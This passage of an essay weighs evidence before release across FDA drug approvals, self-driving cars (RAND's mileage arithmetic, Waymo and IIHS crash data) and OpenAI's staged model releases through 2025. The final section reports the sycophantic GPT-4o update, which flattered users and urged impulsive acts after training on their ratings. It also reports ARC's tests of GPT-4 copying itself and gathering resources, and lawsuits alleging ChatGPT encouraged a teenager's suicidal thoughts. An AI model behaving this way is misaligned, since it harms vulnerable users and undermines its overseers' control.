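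Critics worry about the quality of the evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the number of studies behind each approval had fallen steadily since 2016, and that companies had paid for a growing share of them. Deva Puranam, a former drug-industry safety executive quoted in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*, warned that regulators would mistake lucky results for breakthroughs. He suggested requiring the single trial to be larger and more diverse, and enforcing requirements for studies after approval. Enforcement is especially important because companies often delivered the evidence they had promised under accelerated approval late. Prasad and Makary paired their policy with a plan to collect better data on drugs already in use, but the plan will help only if the FDA acts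 on the data.

Other critics, including former senior FDA officials, objected to how the agency made the change, because Makary and Prasad had announced it in a journal article (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). The agency's decisions were also hard to predict. That same month it refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because it objected to the vaccine the company had used for comparison. A week later it agreed to the review, on condition that Moderna run another study in older adults after approval. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, called for rigorous standards that apply consistently to every product.

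For very rare diseases the FDA has gone further, because there may be too few patients for an ordinary trial. In November 2025 Makary and Prasad proposed a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments such as gene editing tailored to a single patient's mutation, and the agency issued draft guidance in February 2026. Companies must still meet the existing legal standard for safety and effectiveness, but they can do so with evidence that the treatment corrects a well-understood genetic cause, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). In October the FDA added a wider framework meant to make its divisions treat rare diseases consistently. Only about 5 percent of these diseases have an approved treatment, and patient groups quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency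 in flexibility* welcomed the framework. But at a meeting the following month, company executives asked for proof that reviewers would follow it, according to The Legal 500's *FDA Signals A "Fit-for-Purpose" Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026).

Some reformers would undo much of the 1962 law. *Changing What We Ask Of The FDA* (Rangan, 2026) proposes that the agency check only basic safety for drugs that patients or private insurers pay for, and keep the full review of effectiveness for those that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, would cover. This would give desperate patients more choice, but private buyers would again have to judge from experience whether a medicine works. Peltzman thought they did this well, though the heart-drug trial suggests they did not.

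It is uncertain how long the 2026 policies will last. Makary and Prasad had both left their posts by the autumn, and on 30 November the government named Sara Brenner acting commissioner for the second time. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

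## Self-driving cars: how safe before they go on the road

A self-driving car saves lives if it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would have in the same traffic. But deaths are so rare per mile driven that a developer would need to observe an enormous amount of driving to tell a slightly better driver from a slightly worse one. A drug company can learn a good deal about a medicine from a trial of 3,000 people, but a developer of self-driving cars may be unable to get equivalent evidence without putting the cars into general use.

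The self-driving cars discussed here can drive without a person ready to take over, but only in certain places and conditions. Engineers call this Level 4 automation. With driver assistance, which Tesla sells to ordinary car owners, a person is still responsible for the driving.

### The miles needed for proof

By the end of 2015 Google's test cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Two researchers at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, calculated how much further such cars would have to go to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, began with the easiest case, in which the cars never kill anyone during the test. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence that its cars are no worse after n miles without a death, where

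3/n = 1.09/100,000,000

n ≈ 275,000,000

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years to drive about 275 million miles. If one person died during that driving, the same method would require about 435 million miles.

Self-driving cars will eventually kill people, so a more realistic test has to estimate how often they do. If a fleet has had x deaths, chance variation gives that count a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.96 × √x, which is 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. To bring the margin down to 20 percent, the developer needs

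1.96/√x = 0.2

x ≈ 96 deaths

At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would take 400 years to drive. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would take even longer. The table gives the distances for deaths and for more common events.

| What the developer wants to show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
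|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The true rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Better than human drivers, if the cars are really 20 percent better | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The last row allows a one-in-five chance that the test misses a real improvement. Smaller improvements take more miles to prove. For cars only 5 percent safer than human drivers, showing a lower death rate would take 215 billion miles.

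Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so developers can measure injury rates much sooner. But injury rates are only indirect evidence about death rates. A computer that almost never hits anything in slow traffic could still make a rare mistake at high speed.

The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra pointed out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six weeks. But putting 10,000 unproven cars on public roads amounts to releasing them. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion for safety engineers, suggested 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, which would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and noted how many cars Tesla sells. Tesla's customers drive far enough, but with driver assistance a person watches the road and corrects mistakes. The crash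 record therefore measures the person and the software together, and doesn't show how often the software would have crashed by itself.

Another contributor to the same discussion objected that nobody judges a car only by its crash-free miles. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and the contributor argued that test driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Safety cases work this way. Kalra and Paddock also wanted developers to use simulation, staged traffic scenarios and component tests, but doubted that even these could establish before release whether a car was safe. They therefore recommended pilot projects and rules designed from the start to change as the evidence came in.

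### Ten percent better, or ninety?

If some of the evidence can come only from use, someone has to decide how safe the cars should be before people start using them. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared three policies for releasing self-driving cars to consumers, which required the cars to be 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver.

The comparison rests on a simple relationship:

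lives saved in a year = deaths expected without the cars × share of miles they drive × their safety advantage

If 40,000 people die on the roads each year, self-driving cars that drive 5 percent of all miles and are 10 percent safer would save 200 lives a year, while those that drive 80 percent of all miles and are 90 percent safer would save 28,800. Kalra and Groves ran about 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast people would adopt the cars, how fast the cars would improve, how much people would drive and how much safer ordinary cars would become.

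Over 15 years, releasing at 10 percent saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) reports a gain of thousands of lives over that period and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30 years. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives, and in many scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

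RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and drive 80 percent of American miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on near-perfection, so the cars arrive in 2040. They spread somewhat faster but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

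The early, imperfect cars contribute little to that difference. Suppose 40,000 people would otherwise die each year, the cars' share of miles rises steadily to 80 percent over 40 years, and their advantage rises steadily from 10 to 90 percent over the first 15. The formula gives about 840,000 lives saved in 50 years, only 57,000 of them in the first 15. Early release saves so many lives mainly because it starts the slow replacement of people's cars sooner.

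### What the answer depends on

Kalra and Groves assumed that cars would improve faster in wide use than in testing, because the cars' software learns from the situations it encounters and a large fleet encounters more of them. They conceded that about as many people would die either way if the cars could improve quickly without wide release, but thought this implausible. Suppose that, in the simplified example above, 15 years of testing alone would also make the cars 90 percent safer. Holding them back until then and letting them spread at the same pace would save about 440,000 lives instead of 840,000. Waiting would still mean about 400,000 more deaths, even though use would teach the developers nothing that testing wouldn't. The difference nearly disappears only if the cars also spread fast enough after release to make up for the lost years, as a taxi fleet might if one company could simply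 build it.

The policy also assumes that someone can tell when the cars are 10 percent safer. Kalra acknowledged in RAND's article that there was no accepted way to do so. The formula from her earlier work with Paddock implies that the cars would have to drive about 51 billion miles to confirm a 10 percent lower death rate. A regulator who adopted the rule could not enforce it with driving data until long after the cars were in general use.

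The harm from misjudging the cars' safety depends on how quickly people notice the mistake. If cars believed to be 10 percent safer were really 20 percent more dangerous, and drove 5 percent of all miles, they would cause about 400 extra deaths a year. If nobody found out until they drove half of all miles, they would be causing about 4,000 a year. A software fault may be present in every car in the fleet, while a bad driver is a danger in only one car at a time. The fault is also easier to correct everywhere, if the company knows about it.

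RAND worried most about its assumption on public reaction. Kalra said that a backlash against a crash, even by a relatively safe car, "could grind the industry to a halt" and lead to the greatest loss of life of all. In RAND's example, early release saves 1.1 million lives if the public accepts the cars. If a backlash would end the technology for good before it had saved anyone, and waiting carried no such risk, then as a rough estimate, early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded about 47 percent. That threshold is high, but it would be much lower if the cars could be made safe soon without wide release. Kalra and Groves ended by suggesting a middle ground between the 10 percent standard and near-perfection.

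In her 2016 commentary Kalra had considered going further and releasing cars that were not quite as safe as people, if use would improve them fast enough. She also saw a drawback in any minimum standard, which is that makers might build cars only as safe as the rule required. (Kalra's husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a self-driving company, when the 2017 study came out. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced it.)

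The model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, warns that the model predicts neither how fast the cars will spread nor how fast they will improve. It calculates outcomes from the user's guesses. When 500 scenarios agree, the conclusion holds under many different guesses, which is useful, but all 500 share the model's structure. The scenarios did not include a permanent backlash, which was a caveat to the results.

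### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

In 2018 a test car belonging to Uber, the ride-hailing company, struck and killed a pedestrian. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, which General Motors owned, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, probably making the injuries worse. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), says these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes.

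A single crash is very little evidence about a crash rate, so neither case shows whether the cars were more dangerous than human drivers. The federal crash reports don't show this either. Teoh and colleagues judged 35 percent of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough that someone might have called the police, compared with 18 or 19 percent for other companies. But they could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, because only Waymo published enough information about its mileage.

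Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In Phoenix, its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, they drove 70,000 such miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. By September 2026, the company had more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

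Waymo released its cars in stages, and the small first stage in Phoenix limited the possible harm but showed little about safety. At the rate Waymo now uses for comparison, human drivers would have had about 0.3 injury crashes in 74,000 miles, so cars no safer than human drivers would most likely have had none in the first year. Waymo could learn how its cars performed only by letting them drive more. By adding miles gradually, it kept the number of people at risk low while it knew the least about the cars.

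The two failed programmes are also the best available test of the backlash assumption. The reaction was severe enough to end each programme but did not stop the industry. Waymo opened in Phoenix two years after Uber's crash, and it grew fastest after Cruise's. Regulators and passengers evidently distinguished between companies. They may find this harder if the next serious crash involves Waymo, which now accounts for so much of the driving. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

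### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. Over the full distance, those rates imply about 180 injury crashes for Waymo and more than 1,000 for human drivers. If we treat the human rate as exact and allow for chance variation in Waymo's count, the 95 percent interval for the reduction is roughly 80 to 85 percent.

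Waymo reports that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about three such crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the uncertainty interval is wider, from about 85 to 99 percent, but even an 85 percent reduction would be very large.

Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Its cars have now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's easiest case. At the national rate, that distance would produce about three deaths, so even a record with none would only just show that the cars were no worse than human drivers.

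The company calculates these figures itself, and some of its choices affect the result:

- People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury figure on the assumption that reports miss a share of them, using a correction of 32 percent. Without any correction the reduction would still be about 75 percent.
- The comparison leaves out motorways, and the cities have almost no snow. It also does not fully match the time of day, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes.
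- Many of the cars are empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of recent miles in California carried no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, and a taxi that drives two miles for every useful one has twice the opportunity to hit something. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty and only the others counted, its rate would be about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, still only about a third of the human rate.

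Safety comparisons also depend on which human drivers are used as the baseline. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes critics who say that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with the average car on the road, including old cars and distracted drivers, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than a careful person in a modern car. It is less relevant to deciding whether to allow self-driving cars, because they replace the drivers and cars currently on the road.

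Independent evidence comes from Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, which American insurers fund. They took the federal reports of crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then dropped events that were not crashes, or that happened on private land or under manual control. Many of the remaining incidents were trivial, so the three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, with at least two having to agree. This allowed them to compare the results with police records of human drivers.

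Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the rate at 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a 68 percent reduction. Allowing for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the true reduction is plausibly between about 60 and 76 percent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own result. Waymo's cars were 91 percent less likely to rear-end another vehicle and 40 percent less likely to be rear-ended.

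Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. An average across cities is therefore a poor predictor of the crash rate in a new one.

The IIHS study is still a preprint, its method depends on judgement, and it uses mileage and crash descriptions that Waymo supplied. But it corrects for unreported human crashes differently than Waymo does and reaches a similar result. Together, the IIHS and Waymo results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the kinds of city streets where the cars have driven most.

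### How RAND's argument has held up

Waymo did not follow the policy that Kalra and Groves recommended, although its record is often taken as proof that early release was right. Google began testing its cars in 2009, eleven years before the public service opened. In the first large sample, 56.7 million miles, the cars had 79 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). By that measure, Waymo was much closer to the 75 percent policy than to the 10 percent one by the time anyone could measure its safety well, but nobody knows how safe the cars were in 2020.

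The figures since then provide only modest support for the idea that use makes the cars safer.

| Miles covered | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100 million | 80% | 91% |
| About 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| More than 220 million | 82% | 94% |
| 271 million | 82% | 95% |

The first row comes from an analysis by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, described in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025), and the others come from Waymo's (2026) updates. Each row includes all the earlier miles, which makes recent changes harder to see. If the human rate stayed the same, the miles driven after the first 56.7 million had about 83 percent fewer injury crashes, compared with 79 percent for those first miles. The rise in the last column rests on very few crashes and could be chance, so a better description is that the cars stayed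 about as safe while driving nearly five times as far, in more places. That is valuable because a service can easily get worse as it grows, but most of the improvement seems to have come earlier, when Waymo's fleet was small.

RAND's point about the slow spread of the technology has held up better. In its example, consumers started buying self-driving cars in 2020. Six years later, Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, while Americans drive some three trillion miles a year, so its cars drive less than one in every 10,000 miles. At that share, even a perfect driver could prevent only two or three deaths a year. Waymo has grown slowly because it had to develop the technology, map each area and pay for the cars, not because a federal rule required near-perfection. Some large cities have also hesitated to let it in because of traffic disruption and lost driving jobs.

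### Rules without mileage

The federal government has collected information about self-driving cars without first requiring approval of how they drive. When Kalra and Groves wrote in 2017, the Department of Transportation's guidelines were voluntary, and Kalra thought this might reflect uncertainty about what standard to apply and how to test for it. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. States have added their own rules, and since 2014 California has required companies testing these cars to report crashes.

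At first the federal order covered almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, so raw totals were misleading. Infobae counted 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but in the reports that Teoh and colleagues studied, only 22 percent were serious enough that a person might have called the police. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the thresholds closer to what police record for human drivers. This should make comparison easier, although the agency will see fewer of the minor incidents that might give early warning of a fault.

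National rules still don't require companies to report how far their cars drive, and without the mileage, nobody can convert a number of crashes into a rate. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash rate because it volunteers its mileage, but they can't do the same for competitors that don't, which now include Tesla's robotaxi service unless it publishes comparable data. The companies with the worst records have the least reason to volunteer their mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says this leaves no common yardstick for safety claims.

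When IIHS published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He also warned that the present system could not keep track of a large expansion. Three researchers can read 977 crash descriptions, but Teoh and colleagues say this method will not be sustainable as the fleets grow. Waymo itself supports stronger reporting requirements. Companies already record their mileage, so requiring them to report it by city and type of road would add little burden, and regulators could then see whether a service was becoming more dangerous before it reached millions of people.

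Waymo plans to expand to Madrid in 2027. The regulator there has to decide in advance whether to allow its cars, and may use Waymo's American record as evidence. The differences between Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin are a good reason to ask for evidence from local driving too, and to allow only a small number of cars at first.

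## Language models from 2019 to 2025: learning from public use

A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict which word comes next. A regulator can judge a self-driving car by its crashes because the car has one job, but people use the same language model to write essays, fix software, run scams and get advice about their marriages. Its maker can't test every use in advance. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, concluded that it had to release its models to find out what people would do with them.

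### GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage coherently for a page or more, though it usually took a few tries. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed possible abuses, including fake news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and published a version with 124 million. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

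In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the larger versions. A group at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from each version. The scores out of ten were 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also found that they could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and other extremists.

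OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but didn't consider it accurate enough to use alone. For example, if one article in a hundred were synthetic and the detector also wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine articles, then out of 10,000 articles it would catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 genuine ones. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

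By November 2019 OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Those nine months were also weak evidence about how more capable models would be used. Staged release gave the company limited control. Anyone could download and keep the published files, so OpenAI could only withhold versions it had not yet released. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own GPT-2, and other organisations released larger models before November.

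### GPT-3 and the first lessons from misuse

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and let approved customers send it text and receive replies through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the fees would pay for its research, few customers could afford to run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. Before a customer's product went live, OpenAI's reviewers asked how open-ended the product was, who would use it and how the customer planned to prevent abuse. OpenAI could reverse this release, unlike GPT-2's. Because the API also brought in money, it is hard to tell how much of the decision was due to caution.

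OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of attempts to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for dangers such as political disinformation, but it also found people using the model to promote dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies. It had either not foreseen these uses or not expected them to be so common.

OpenAI had assumed that propagandists would want long articles, so it limited how much text the model could produce at once. After a pilot study with longer texts, it concluded that the limit did little to prevent violations of its rules. It came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading material were the greater danger.

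OpenAI admitted that it had not filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training text as strictly as it might have, because it had first thought of the model as an internal research project. It also admitted that it had responded slowly to some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. OpenAI also found that customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version it had trained to follow users' intentions as part of its safety research. The company warned that safety and commercial value would not always coincide.

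OpenAI would have struggled to learn some of this in a laboratory. The length limit is a good example, because the company made a forecast, checked it against real use and found that it was wrong. But OpenAI published no detailed figures on misuse, and it could count only what it detected. A competent government's disinformation campaign would be harder to spot than medical spam, so OpenAI's records may understate how common such campaigns were.

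### ChatGPT and GPT-4

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational model, to the public for free. OpenAI (2022) called it a research preview and the latest step in its iterative deployment. The company hoped users would report problems it did not already know about, and offered prizes for useful reports.

OpenAI badly underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes an account of the launch in which employees bet on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise that it had launched. OpenAI had first released GPT-3 to a small group of approved customers, which limited the harm from a bad surprise, but it launched ChatGPT without that protection.

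OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and correcting it before releasing it in March 2023. More than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry and computer security helped look for dangers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money or other resources. The group found the model ineffective at this but did not have access to the final version.

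ChatGPT's users also helped make GPT-4 safer. OpenAI used answers that users had flagged as false to make GPT-4 more accurate, and it scored 19 percentage points higher than the previous model on a test of avoiding false statements. OpenAI ran that test itself, but this is still the clearest case in these years of one release improving the next model.

OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to predict whether GPT-4's release would speed up a race between AI developers. They expected that waiting another six months would reduce this effect, but OpenAI released the model without the extra delay.

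### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI argued in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that even extensive testing could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its models. It therefore wanted to release each system to a gradually growing group, with substantial safeguards, and improve it based on what the company learned.

OpenAI also argued that society needs time to adapt, and that people can discuss a technology more usefully, and governments can write better rules for it, once the public has tried it. In February 2023, OpenAI published its plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. It wrote that a gradual transition would let people work out what they wanted while the stakes were still fairly low. By releasing weaker versions first, it hoped to avoid having only "one shot to get it right".

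In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. If that were true, developers could learn little about future models from present ones, and could only rehearse by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expected a continuous series of steadily more useful systems, each similar enough to the next for its lessons to carry over, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

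Wildavsky's case for trial and error assumes that people will encounter small errors before large ones. Iterative deployment can satisfy that assumption if AI progress is continuous.

OpenAI did not claim that the policy would suit every model. It wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. In 2025 it suggested it might limit a dangerous model to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed. Neither document specifies the evidence that would trigger such a change, though the 2025 one refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing models for severe dangers.

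### Who has to prove what?

In its 2025 document, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its old belief in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and helped write the 2019 announcement, replied that none of the caution had depended on that belief, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said that OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment in 2019, because it released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step.

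The 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage. In it, OpenAI cited the danger of spam, impersonation and fake news as its reason for withholding the model, and didn't mention a sudden arrival of AGI. OpenAI also called the decision an experiment that might help with harder decisions later, so the purpose was partly practice, but a company can practice for better models without expecting a sudden jump. Brundage's claim that the release was "100% consistent" with the later policy goes slightly too far, because OpenAI didn't adopt the staged release until three months after it withheld the model.

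Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the new account treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and called this a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but in the same document it committed to acting before risks fully materialise, so on paper it did not demand proof of imminent danger. How it acted when the evidence was ambiguous would be a better test, and such a case arose within two months.

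The philosopher Moti Mizrahi had made a blunter objection in a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, calling iterative deployment "utterly empty as a safety measure". He imagined a drug company announcing that it would sell a medicine with known safety problems so that people could get a feel for it, and wrote that nobody would take this seriously. He wanted AI companies to bear the same burden of proof as drug companies, with trials on informed volunteers before release.

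OpenAI learned from releasing its earlier models, dropping a mistaken assumption about how GPT-3 would be misused and making GPT-4 more accurate. It can also replace a model on its own computers for every user in about a day. Drug trials would be hard to copy too, because researchers can test a drug against its stated purpose, while people use ChatGPT for almost anything. Mizrahi's comparison with medicine is more persuasive about who makes the decisions. In medicine, volunteers agree to the experiment and a public authority judges the result, whereas OpenAI chose what to measure and judged the results itself.

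### Does each model teach about the next?

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted iterative deployment for the models of the time, with proper precautions, but rejected the assumption that progress would stay smooth enough for it. Even if models improve gradually, he argued, there may be points at which the old safeguards stop working, and the new ability that defeats them could also make their failure more dangerous. He also argued that if progress is exponential, a developer that waits for visible harm will respond too late.

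He interpreted the history of GPT-2 differently from OpenAI. The model turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that in advance, and the careful release was meant to find out. In his view, iterative deployment is a good policy only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, but that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from anything it had released before.

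OpenAI had partly conceded this, writing that lessons from earlier models and training methods were "useful but not definitive" for future ones. That is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusion that releasing one model is the way to make the next one safe. The developer would need to check at each step which old lessons still held, and to do much of that checking before release.

Mowshowitz also thought that OpenAI had left out the main effect of releasing ChatGPT, which was to attract enormous interest and investment to AI. If early release speeds up the technology, society loses some of the time it was supposed to gain to prepare. The forecasters OpenAI consulted about GPT-4 had expected a similar effect. OpenAI could reply that people will not start preparing for something they have never seen. It is plausible that release both sped up development and prompted preparation, but nobody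 has measured which effect was larger.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated it repeatedly. On Thursday 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

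The fault came partly from an attempt to learn from users. In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The April update added scores based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the ratings and several other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

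The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

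The trial with users could show whether people liked the answers but not whether the answers were good for them. A drug trial that relies on a poor substitute measure has the same weakness. The decision also fits Brundage's warning about the burden of proof, because the testers' doubts had little influence without figures to support them.

OpenAI could have found this problem without a general release, since a direct test for sycophancy would probably have caught it in the April update. The company had mentioned sycophancy in a footnote to the *GPT-4 System Card* two years earlier, noting that it can get worse as models grow. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet made their work part of its launch checks.

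OpenAI responded by adding such tests. It also promised to block a launch over faults in a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. It planned to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. Willison (2025), who had called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", thought the second resembled a good engineering report on a system failure.

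The correction was fast because the fault showed up in ordinary conversations, millions of people encountered it at once, and OpenAI could replace the model centrally. These conditions were unusually favourable, and a rarer harm would have been much harder to notice. If the update had seriously harmed one user in 100,000, it could have harmed about 5,000 people a week, and a small trial would probably have missed the harm, as drug trials miss rare side effects.

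### Vulnerable users and long conversations

Harm to people in distress surfaced much more slowly. The GPT-4 system card had warned in 2023 that people might rely on the model too much, but it focused on the risk that they would trust wrong answers or lose skills. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued another chatbot company, Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbots for months. In March 2025 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a four-week study of nearly 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but the study could not establish whether heavy use caused this.

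After withdrawing the sycophantic update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier. It acknowledged that such use had not been a primary focus.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over suicides.

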